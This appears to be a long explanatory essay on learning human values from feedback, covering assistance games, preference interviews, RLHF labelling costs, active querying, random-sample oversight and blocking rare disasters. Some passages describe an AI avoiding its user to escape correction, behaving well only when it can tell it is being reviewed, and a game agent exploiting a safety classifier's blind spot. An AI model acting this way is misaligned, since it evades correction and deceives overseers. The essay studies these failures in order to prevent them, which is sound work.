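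Shah acknowledges that the analogy fails in one respect, since a driver knows the destination but people often don't know what they want. Someone therefore has to look after the process by which they find out, and protect it from manipulation. The original assistance game leaves this out, because its θ never changes and the human knows it from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies simulated people who are still learning which options they like. A robot that took their learning into account improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner in the study, while one that assumed they already knew their preferences could leave them worse off than no help at all.

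### Could an AI prefer not to hear the answer?

An AI that keeps asking can have a reason to avoid the answers if it is built in the most obvious way, to maximise its current best estimate of the reward and update that estimate as information arrives. The delivery robot's best estimate is that home is worth 1 and the office 0. One route home goes past the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If she sees the robot, there is a 40% chance that she will redirect it to the office, which is worth 0 by the current estimate. Passing her is therefore worth 0.6 by that estimate and avoiding her is worth 1, so the robot would accept a detour that reduced its reward by up to 0.4, which is exactly how much her answer would have been worth to her. Shah makes the same point about more capable systems, for which disabling the part that learns values could score very well on the current estimate.

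The Arbital essay offers two solutions, one of which is to teach the AI preferences about process. Anyone asked whether the robot should dodge its user to avoid correction would say no, and the robot can learn that like any other preference. A reader of Shah's argument similarly suggested making people's disapproval of tampering outweigh anything the AI could gain by it, and Shah thought the idea promising.

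The other solution, used in assistance games, is to define the AI's goal once, as whatever all the evidence, including future evidence, shows the user wants. The user's answer at the restaurant then changes the robot's beliefs but not its goal, so the detour only loses information. This solution is cleaner, but it requires the AI to reason correctly about the probabilities of everything people might want, which no real system can do exactly. Lessons about process are easier to give to a system with limited memory and approximate reasoning, though they seem more ad hoc. The essay concludes that the problem is not a serious obstacle, which seems right for the simple robot.

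### Does asking well require good values already?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI alignment researcher, raises a harder problem in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* He is responding to Shah's proposal that a well-motivated AI could simply ask people what they prefer. The AI would explain the options and their consequences, and if the answer depended on the wording of the question, it would ask people how they wanted to be asked.

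Armstrong objects that the procedure depends mostly on the AI being "well-motivated." A malevolent AI would follow the letter of the procedure and subvert its purpose. One that cared only about the procedure might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who always gave it feedback. Even a well-meaning AI has to know when to ask. "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it is vital if a cat is trapped between the AI and the wall. An AI that already knows what people care about can much more easily choose which questions to ask and word them without steering the answer. Armstrong concludes that human feedback works best when the AI is already well aligned.

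A reader replied that a person can help someone without knowing everything they value. The reader thought a person could even help an alien, and would make mistakes but probably not catastrophic ones. Armstrong doubted this because the person would first need to understand how the alien's mind worked. The reader agreed, and said the person should learn this first and be very cautious until then.

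Armstrong argues that an AI needs a reasonable estimate of L, the harm a mistake would do in the delivery example, before it can tell that a question is worth asking. Pretraining has made L easier to estimate, because current language models are trained on a great deal of text about cats and walls. But an AI can know that people would care about something without being disposed to ask them, and training has to instill that disposition before the questions can help. Armstrong suggests a gradual route, in which other methods make the AI disposed to ask sincerely, the answers improve its grasp of human values, and this improves its later questions.

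### An assistant that builds houses

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with perhaps a dozen possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid where each position can hold one of ten block types. The assistant can't see the plan. It watches the person build and adds or removes blocks itself. Each correct change earns the pair one point, and each wrong one loses them a point.

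A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might obstruct the person to place more blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, and another predicts the person's next actions. The system then uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, as chess programs do. It trained with a simulated person. The researchers built the simulation from 18 recorded sessions with five people and added a planning program to make its pace more realistic.

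Working with a simulated partner, AssistanceZero did about 26% of the building on houses it had never seen, and the partner needed 179 building actions instead of the 245 it needed alone. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert did about 3% of the building and saved the partner only a handful of actions. Sixteen real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of five, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

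The assistant learned as much from those few broken blocks as it would have from many labels. But during training a computer could check every block against the plan. An office assistant couldn't be trained that way, because nobody can produce a correct plan for when to keep a colleague's secret. Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version for language models, in which one model plays a user with a hidden task, the assistant talks with it, and another model with access to the task judges the result. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because only the final outcome would count. They had not built this version, and its value would depend heavily on how closely the simulated user resembled a real one.

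Theorists have since found more cases that computers can handle efficiently. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over repeated interactions. The methods guarantee that the pair's total shortfall from about 63% of the best achievable result grows over T rounds roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if they agree on a simple code beforehand, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution to the game when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, as one plain answer would in the delivery example.

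### Interviews by language models

A language model can ask people about their values. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 388 people, who each spent up to five minutes telling GPT-4 about their preferences. Some answered its questions, some wrote a description unaided, and some labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted their opinions of 16 articles, their judgements on 28 cases of stealing bread, or which of 54 email addresses they would consider valid. For articles and email addresses, its predictions were better after open-ended questions than after written descriptions. They were no better for stealing bread, the only moral topic.

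Models don't automatically ask good questions. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested whether 21 leading models could discover how users wanted problems explained, and in 29% of attempts their replies suited the user less well than a generic one. Training can help. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the questions that led to good replies for simulated users. After two rounds, its replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

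Another way to ask fewer questions is to learn in advance which preferences go together. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system that asks five questions and infers the user's other preferences. If a user dislikes a conversational tone, for example, it asks next about formal definitions. In tests with simulated users, it scored between 77 and 87 on four sets of problems, where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Asking nothing and assuming that everyone had average preferences scored between 72 and 82, so the five questions added only four to six points.

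*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used real answers to the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, immigration and trust. Given about 130 of a person's answers, the system predicted their other answers 8.7 percentage points more accurately than it could with no information about them. The researchers also had the system choose the most informative question each time and, much like the delivery robot, stop when the best remaining question was expected to add too little information. It stopped after 6% of the questionnaire, and those answers gave 94% of the benefit of the full set when used to steer a language model's choices.

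A much longer interview did not measurably improve a model's predictions of people's choices. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten broad questions about their lives and three to five follow-ups tailored to their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers correctly with the full transcripts and 39.2% with no information about them. Always choosing the most popular answer would have scored 40.7%. For 85% of the errors on multiple-choice dilemmas, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice. The interviews did make it easier to guess people's personality types.

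The most likely explanation for the difference is what the interviewers asked about. Xu and colleagues predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey, while Su and colleagues tried to predict particular decisions from life stories. An hour-long interview about an employee's character may not reveal whether she would want the gas alarm reported, but a single question about the alarm probably would. This favours asking when a decision comes up over trying to learn a person's values in advance.

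People may check an assistant's recommendations less carefully after it asks them a question, even a well-timed one, and the delivery calculation leaves this out. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock, and for half of them the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Some of its recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were especially likely to miss errors in parts of the decision that the questions had covered. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of receiving a more personal answer, but the two also occur together in real assistants.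 An assistant that asks good questions may therefore receive fewer of the corrections it needs.

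## How many human judgements does it take?

Well-chosen questions save people work, but may still leave more than they can do. Suppose the company behind the engineering firm's assistant sells it to thousands of firms, and it writes a million replies a day. If a person needs two minutes to judge a reply, judging all of them would take about 33,000 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 4,200 people. The company can double the number of replies by renting more computers more easily than it can find twice as many careful readers.

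RLHF needs people to judge only a sample of the AI's replies. The strongest objection about cost is that even this sample has to be large and goes out of date whenever the AI changes, so the developer has to keep paying for new judgements.

### Why old labels are hard to reuse

Christiano explained in Arbital's *Efficient feedback* why human judgements of an AI's behaviour are harder to reuse than image labels. Once people have labelled a set of photographs, researchers can train any number of image recognition programs on it, because the right label for a photograph doesn't depend on the program. But a judgement of an assistant's reply applies to that reply, and another assistant may never write anything similar. An AI that acts in the world also changes its surroundings, so two systems that behave differently face different situations and need different feedback.

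His example is a system that answers questions. Its developers could collect answers written by people into a reusable database and train the system to reproduce them. But this treats every other answer as equally wrong, and it pushes the system to answer as a person would, even where it could do better or ought to admit ignorance of something any person would know. Imitation's usual weakness also applies, because the system will make mistakes that nobody in the database made, and users will react to them. Scoring the system's own answers solves these problems, but the scores suit only that system, and people have to keep scoring as its answers change.

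Chatbot developers likewise collect comparisons on the assumption that the best data comes from the most recent versions of the model in training, according to the RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Scaling Up AI Alignment* (Singh, 2026) describes human feedback as "limited and difficult to elicit", after fifty years in which AI advanced largely by needing less of it.

Roboticists who train robot arms with an operator's live corrections report the same shortage. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call it a "human bottleneck" because operators tire, react at uneven speeds and are expensive by the hour. Their software replaces the operator with a single recorded demonstration and steers the arm back when it strays more than two centimetres from the recorded path. On five of six tasks, such as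 plugging in a USB connector or hanging up a spoon, the arm learned to succeed every time, at least as quickly as it did with an operator. But people still had to mark which attempts succeeded, and the method needs a recorded path that is known to work, which doesn't exist for the employee's job search.

### How many labels developers have used

The published counts vary widely. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 33,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For each prompt, a person ranked four to nine answers, and the developers trained on every pair in the ranking, or roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, but the pairs carry overlapping information. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs and has 362,880 possible outcomes,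 so by Turing's reckoning it conveys at most about 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 unrelated comparisons could.

Meta used far more labels a year later. *Llama 2* (2023) describes over a million human comparisons, made in 14 weekly batches with new answers from the improving model. With each batch, raters called a larger share of pairs nearly equal, because both answers were now usually good. Choices between nearly equal answers are close to random, so the labels probably became less informative just as the model had subtler things to learn.

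More recent open datasets are smaller and more careful. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of 40,476 comparisons made for NVIDIA by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people independently judged each pair and wrote a sentence or two of justification, so the dataset required at least 121,000 judgements, not counting those for pairs the researchers discarded because people disagreed too much. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Wang and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring such specialists despite having the strongest models, which suggests that the companies found human judgement worth paying for.

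NVIDIA's later models show that old labels can be reused more than Christiano's argument implies. The answers in HelpSteer3 came from 17 language models that were popular in August 2024. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, including 36,000 from this dataset and 10,000 from its predecessor. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also used HelpSteer3, along with some synthetic safety data and a selection of votes from a public website where people compare chatbots. So did *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which added some newer human comparisons.

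Human judgements of one system's answers can be reused for another because the reward model can generalise from the first system's answers to the second's. The reward models in the two Nemotron 3 projects began as a capable language model with 235 billion parameters, which had already learned a good deal about what people like. They were also generative, meaning they write out an assessment instead of only producing a number, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which such models generalised better than the standard kind. Christiano's point still applies in a weaker form, since old judgements lose value as the policy changes but don't become worthless.

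Developers have trained useful assistants with tens of thousands to about a million comparisons, a tiny number compared with the replies those assistants go on to write. None of these counts comes from the most capable closed models, so they don't establish how much human judgement the best assistants require.

### What the labels cost in working time

The labour needed for a million comparisons depends mainly on how long people spend on each one. The raters who compared clips of simulated robots in 2017 needed three to five seconds. Comparing long written answers takes much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people spent 419 seconds on average choosing the better of two answers to a deliberately difficult question. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), which covered models that interpret images, one question in the group with long answers took more than eight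 minutes.

The table gives the total in person-years of 2,000 working hours, with one judge for each comparison.

| Comparisons | 4 seconds each | 2 minutes each | 7 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 200,000 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 12 |
| 1 million | 0.6 | 17 | 58 |
| 1 billion | 560 | 17,000 | 58,000 |

At two minutes each, Meta's 14 weeks of comparisons would have kept about 60 people busy full time, a modest team for a large company. Even at an assumed $100 an hour, a million such comparisons would cost $3.3 million. The objection becomes serious at a billion comparisons, which would cost $3.3 billion and need a workforce the size of a small town. Using three judges for each pair would triple these figures.

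A judgement about values may take closer to seven minutes than two. To decide whether the assistant should have kept the employee's secret, a rater must read the conversation, work out who could be harmed and perhaps find out what the firm's staff expect. Some of these judgements also require people who know the setting, and it may not be possible to find more of them immediately, even with enough money to pay for more hours.

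### Do more labels keep helping?

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models and found sharply diminishing returns from scaling up several parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When they trained a policy on over 200,000 prompts, its results on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly and then levelled off, although the reward model's scores kept climbing. Letting the policy try four answers per prompt raised its average test result from 50.7 to 53.5, but letting it try 16 raised it only to 53.6. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. The average improvement on reasoning tests was 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters and 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

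The policy practised on the 200,000 prompts and the reward model scored its answers without any new human judgement, so this result does not show that human labels soon stop helping. When Hou and colleagues gave the reward model itself more training data, it kept improving. With 40 solutions to each mathematics question, its ability to pick out good answers rose almost in a straight line as they increased the number of questions to 11,000. New questions helped more than further solutions to the same questions. These labels marked mathematics solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not carry over to questions of discretion, where people disagree. On a test of general chat quality, the smaller of two reward models worked better, and the researchers suspected that the larger one had learned the noise in people's preferences.

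*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a selected portion of newly collected prompts to the policy's training and found that raising that portion from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse. The paper's explanation is that good training prompts are scarce. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer with a fixed budget should pay for judgements on varied, well-chosen cases before paying for more practice of the same kind. Hou and colleagues blame the plateau partly on errors in the reward model, which more practice can't correct.

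### Asking about the most disputed answers

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) respond to the cost objection in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, arguing that the usual methods waste most of the labels they collect. Their method used fewer than 20,000 labels gathered during training to match the result of 200,000 labels gathered in one batch.

The policy was a version of Google's Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. In each round, it wrote 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the software picked two answers per prompt for a judge to compare. The 64 choices updated the reward model, which then updated the policy before the next round. The policy also trained on 64 more prompts per round without any judgements, using the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Every judgement therefore influenced which answers were compared next, and the reward model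 kept up with the policy as it changed.

Earlier versions of this loop tended to collapse, with performance rising for a while and then dropping steeply. When the policy trains on a pair of answers, the signal for the first is p − ½, where p is the predicted probability that people would prefer it to the second. An answer that people would probably reject therefore gets a negative signal. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal.

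The software chooses the two answers by estimating where the reward model's predictions are most uncertain. The researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting values, and trained them all on the same choices. The networks' predictions become similar where those choices provide enough evidence, but still differ elsewhere because of the starting values. Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs, and for each pair every network predicts the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. The software shows the judge the pair for which these 100 predictions vary most.

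A pair can be a close call without being worth asking about. Suppose two replies to the manager both politely decline to discuss a colleague, and all 100 networks predict a 50% chance that people will prefer the first. Because the predictions are identical, their variance is zero, and a human judgement would add little. Now suppose that one reply declines and the other hints at an answer by suggesting that the manager talk to the employee about her future. If half the networks predict a 10% chance that people will prefer the hint and half predict 90%, the variance is 0.16, and a single judgement will show that half of them were badly wrong. One of the researchers' examples asked for the sentiment of a remark about drinking water. The least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

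At two minutes per label, one person would need four months to produce 20,000 labels and more than three years to produce 200,000. The researchers fitted curves to their results and extrapolated to larger numbers of labels. By this extrapolation, a million labels gathered by their method would be as effective as a billion gathered in one batch, which would reduce the labelling time from 17,000 person-years to 17.

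The thousandfold figure is a forecast, because the one-batch method had at most 200,000 labels to learn from and its curve is extrapolated to 5,000 times that number. The tenfold saving was measured, but the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, since it is with a method that gathers every label before training, which careful developers already avoid. Meta, for instance, collected its comparisons in weekly rounds. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter commentary on the study, notes that periodic collection and a plain online loop both helped, though neither closed the gap.

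The judge in these experiments was also a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The researchers chose a model much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be too complicated for the policy to represent easily, as people's may be. But its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the method assumes, and people's choices don't. The researchers also used the same simulator to evaluate the finished policy, so the experiment could not have detected whether the policy had learned to score well in ways that people would dislike.

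Finally, the reported score is an average over 1,000 ordinary prompts about writing, coding, science and similar topics. The software chose which answers to compare, but it took the prompts in random order, and the researchers leave choosing prompts for future work. A case as rare as the disconnected gas alarm, at one in a million conversations, would probably not appear among the 200,000 training prompts.

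Other researchers have had less success with active querying. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters, using an online method that trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Active selection gave no consistent advantage over random selection, and made each round of questions and training take about 20 times as long. Its one clear benefit was that it prevented one small model from losing much of its general ability, which sometimes happened when the model was trained on random pairs.

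This result doesn't refute the DeepMind one, because the selection rules differ. Oh and colleagues' rule chose prompts on which the policy's answers varied widely, then the pairs of answers that the policy itself rated furthest apart. The policy may already be sure about such pairs. The DeepMind rule selects for disagreement among many predictions. Asghari and colleagues also tried working without a separate reward model and couldn't make that approach competitive. The evidence is therefore stronger for keeping labels up to date than for choosing them cleverly, because the benefit of choosing depends heavily on the rule. A rule similar to DeepMind's had already made some policies worse in the robot experiments of 2017.

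### What theory guarantees

Theorists have asked whether any rule for choosing comparisons is guaranteed to work. They usually measure success by regret, which is how far the policy in use falls short of the best possible policy, summed over all rounds. As in the guarantees for assistance games, regret must grow more slowly than the number of rounds for the policy to keep improving.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that a sensible-looking rule can fail for an extremely long time. The rule selects answers that might turn out to be much better than a fixed standard. Suppose there is one good answer, worth 1 point, and two bad ones worth nothing, and the good answer is the standard. The rule selects the bad answers because it is not yet clear how they compare with the good one. But it keeps pairing them with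 each other, so the results don't show how either compares with the good one.

In this example, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays half a point or more below the best for exp(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the highest possible reward and β is again the strength of the brake on the policy. With r = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 240 million comparisons.

To fix this, Li and Yan compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard improves along with the learner. They proved that regret then grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that don't depend on T. For the small values of β that developers use, the exponent is close to one half, so a hundred times as many comparisons would reduce the bound on average regret to roughly a tenth.

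The guarantee assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a fixed reward behind their choices. The proof also covers only a single situation with a limited list of possible answers, whereas an assistant faces endless prompts and can write almost anything. In the simplest version, with no brake, the bound on the average shortfall is about A²/√T points for A possible answers and T comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten answers, it takes more than 10,000 comparisons to bring the bound below one point, and with a thousand answers it takes about a trillion. Actual performance can be much better than the bound, but a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many labels an assistant needs.

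A worst-case bound is also a poor guide when most problems are easier than the worst case. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, gave the first problem-specific guarantee for active querying and proved that its main term is the best possible up to a constant factor. Their methods also needed fewer labels than existing ones on real comparison data. Theory now supports the idea that choosing comparisons well can save labels, though in models much simpler than a conversation.

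### Reviewing a random sample

These reductions all apply to training. Somebody still has to monitor an assistant once it is in use, and Christiano proposed a way to do this that need not take more human work as the number of actions grows. As Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes it, the AI has a very small chance, for example 0.001%, of consulting a person about each decision. Whether or not it consults anyone, it predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. Christiano called this counterfactual oversight because the AI nearly always follows a judgement that nobody has actually made.

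For the assistant that writes a million replies a day, a 0.001% chance of reviewing each reply means ten reviews a day. At an hour each, these would take ten hours a day instead of 33,000. The reviews would go into the training data to improve the assistant's predictions and keep them current as what people want changes.

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains why the sample should be random and drawn after the AI has decided. If the AI can't predict which decisions people will review, and it behaves well on those, it must also behave well on the rest, at least on average. If the assistant could recognise a review in advance, it might be discreet only when somebody was checking.

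The number of reviews needed to estimate how often an AI gives bad replies depends on how precise the estimate must be, and hardly at all on how many replies the AI gives. If 2% of the assistant's replies are bad, a random sample of 2,500 will usually give an estimate between 1.5% and 2.5%, whether the sample comes from a million replies or a billion. People can therefore do this part of the work even when the AI produces far more replies than they could read.

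Counterfactual oversight also lets an assistant reply without waiting for a review, which can take place the following week. An assistant that had to ask before every reply would be useless to a manager who wants an answer now. Reviewers don't have to rush, so they should make fewer mistakes, and a committee or even a whole electorate could take the reviewer's place. Many similar systems can share the same reviews. Developers may also spend less time writing detailed rules for each domain, since the reviewer can weigh considerations nobody anticipated.

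It doesn't remove the need to learn to predict the reviewer. That may take a great many reviews if the system understands people poorly, but could take only a few if it understands them well, just as someone told "Please be careful with those boxes" knows not to drop them. Reviewers also need enough practice to stay competent. If the assistant hears secrets, every review shows a stranger what an employee said in confidence, a problem Christiano doesn't discuss.

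Random review is in some tension with active querying. In the interview *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), Christiano recommended reviewing the decisions that would most reduce uncertainty. His example was a phone that interrupts a call with a calendar reminder for the first time and can't tell whether its owner minded. An AI learns more from such cases than from typical ones, but a sample made up of them doesn't show how it behaves in general. A developer could keep a small random sample for measuring behaviour and use the remaining hours to review informative cases.

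A random sample is least useful for decisions that are both rare and harmful. If the assistant has already told a manager about an employee's job search, a review next week can't undo the damage. And if the assistant has a million conversations a day, one of which concerns a disconnected gas alarm, reviewers who check ten random conversations a day will see such a case about once every 270 years on average.

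## What does it cost to teach an AI about rare situations?

People have to find or invent cases as rare as the disconnected gas alarm before they can teach the assistant about them, and that takes work too. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured this work in video games, where the goal was for a program to learn to play without ever making certain disastrous moves, even early in training.

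### Blocking disasters before they happen

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't prevent disasters during training, because a program learns that a move is disastrous by making it. Saunders and colleagues therefore put a person between the program and the game. The person saw the screen and the move the program had chosen, and could replace a disastrous move with a safe one. The program received a penalty whenever this happened. The software recorded every move and whether the person had blocked it. After four and a half hours, the researchers used these records to train a classifier, a neural network that sorts moves into safe and disastrous. The classifier then took over the blocking while the program practised at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set the threshold for blocking low, accepting some needless blocks to miss as few disasters as possible.

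They also decided what counted as a disaster in each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level, which happens mainly when the Coyote catches the player. A last-moment correction can prevent any of these. Without supervision, the programs caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game.

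With supervision, the programs learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well and caused no disasters. The Pong classifier also worked on programs outside its training data, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, so those four and a half hours of labels stayed useful when the program changed.

The results were worse in Road Runner. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the unsupervised level. The program could earn more points by repeating the first level than by playing the harder second level, and dying at the right moment sent it back. The classifier blocked the usual ways of doing this, but by trial and error the program learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote. That position looked unlike the others, and the classifier did not block the death. The program had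 exploited the classifier's errors, much as a policy exploits errors in a reward model.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the classifier, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained it again. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without supervision. That was a large improvement for 20 minutes of work, though some deaths still occurred.

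Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a penalty alone would stop a program from making disastrous moves. A person blocked these moves at first. After that, the program could make them but lost a large number of points each time. It never stopped making them completely. In Pong, a program that had mastered the game under the classifier's supervision still attempted the forbidden move about once in 80 games. When the researchers switched off its learning and made it always choose its most probable move, the attempts stopped. With learning on, the probability it gave to the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 30 percent.

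The researchers concluded that the program was forgetting. Once it avoids a disaster, its new experience contains no reminders of it, and further training on other things can make it forget the lesson. Teaching an AI about a rare situation therefore takes ongoing work, because developers have to keep such cases in the training data or leave a permanent guard in place.

### A formula for the supervisor's time

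Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time with a simple product:

C = t × ρ × N

Here *t* is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations per disaster, and *N* is the number of example disasters the classifier needs. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a disaster, and 120 disasters were enough. The product is 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours.

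The program had little training during those hours, so it attempted disasters often. After about 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. The researchers used 120 examples to teach a network to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen. If they had started with a program that already avoided disasters this well, collecting those examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 1.3 person-years of work.

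The better an AI already behaves, the longer people must watch to see it go wrong. Saunders and colleagues estimated that their method would take at least a year of human time on the video game Montezuma's Revenge if falling off a ledge counted as a disaster, because programs of the time might take 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges.

For the engineering firm's assistant, the formula gives four million hours of work, or 2,000 person-years, assuming two minutes per conversation, one relevant conversation in a million and 120 examples needed. Nearly all of that time would go to finding the relevant conversations, since judging the 120 would take only four hours.

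Most of the remedies that Saunders and colleagues suggest therefore aim to reduce ρ. The program could look for disasters early on, perhaps in a simulation, so that the supervisor sees many quickly. The supervisor could also take breaks when the program is far from danger or in situations the classifier already handles well. A classifier that learned from fewer examples would reduce *N*, and explanations of why a move was disastrous might help it do so. Programs that learn faster could make matters worse, because they soon stop providing examples of disasters.

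Some disasters start with a mistake made well before the last moment, such as an assistant promising to keep the technician's secret before hearing it. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extends the blocking scheme to such cases. The software uses a learned model of the environment to predict several steps ahead, and it replaces the current action if the classifier finds a disaster anywhere in the prediction. On five simulated control tasks, such as steering a sluggish puck around a barrier, this caused fewer disasters than the original scheme. The method needs a model that predicts well in dangerous situations, where there is usually the least experience to learn from.

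### How many judgements a rare case needs

A short calculation separates the cost of judging rare cases from the cost of finding them. Suppose the assistant has to learn whether to keep a secret when a safety device is out of action. The judges are honest, but the cases are difficult, so each judgement is right with probability ½ + *e*, independently of the others. The developers collect *T* judgements and follow the majority. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most exp(−2Te²). To bring this down to a chosen level *d*, they need

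T = ln(1/d) / (2e²)

With judges who are right 60% of the time (*e* = 0.1) and an acceptable error of 1% (*d* = 0.01), this comes to about 230 judgements. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and about 130 would be enough in practice. More accurate judges reduce the number sharply, because it is inversely proportional to the square of *e*. If they are right 90% of the time, 15 judgements are enough.

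If only a share α of cases is relevant and the developers label cases at random, they need T/α labels to get T useful ones. If one case in 1,000 is relevant, they need 230,000 labels to get 230 useful ones. The table assumes two minutes per judgement.

| Share of relevant cases | Random cases needed | Time to judge all of them | Time to judge the 230 relevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 230,000 | 3.8 person-years | 8 hours |
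| 1 in 100,000 | 23 million | 380 person-years | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 230 million | 3,800 person-years | 8 hours |

A perfect automatic flag for relevant cases would reduce the human work to the last column. Software would still have to screen all the cases in the second column, which it can do cheaply, but it can't make the relevant ones arrive sooner. If the assistant has a million conversations a day and one of them concerns a disabled alarm, the developers will wait 230 days for their 230 examples, and the assistant will have handled most of those cases before it has fully learned how.

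Real flags are also imperfect, and their errors matter more as relevant cases become rarer. Suppose a flag catches 80% of relevant cases and wrongly marks 1% of the others. At one relevant case in 1,000, people have to read about 13 marked conversations to find a relevant one, or roughly 3,100 in all. At one in a million, they have to read 12,500 to find a relevant one, or 2.9 million in all, which takes 48 person-years.

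On balance, these figures support the reply to the scaling objection. Teaching one kind of rare case takes only eight hours, and a thousand kinds would take about four person-years, less than one round of labelling for a large chatbot. The calculation is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the assistant learns nothing about disabled alarms from anything else. But it applies only to kinds of case that somebody can already recognise.

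### Rare feedback and wrong feedback

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, attempts to prove how much harm feedback can do when it is unreliable in a rare set of cases. Gaikwad imagines two possible worlds that differ only in those cases, where the best action in one world is the wrong action in the other. The learner has to work out from people's judgements which world it is in. According to the paper, after *n* random cases any method will choose the wrong world with probability at least

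¼ exp(−nακ), where κ = 4e · atanh(2e)

If one case in 1,000 is relevant and e = 0.1, then κ is about 0.081. After 10,000 random cases, any method would still be wrong at least 11% of the time, and reducing the error rate to 1% would take at least 40,000 cases. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which 230,000 cases were certainly enough. The paper states that a flag for the relevant cases solves the problem with *T* useful labels, though its query count also includes the T/α cases the flag has to screen.

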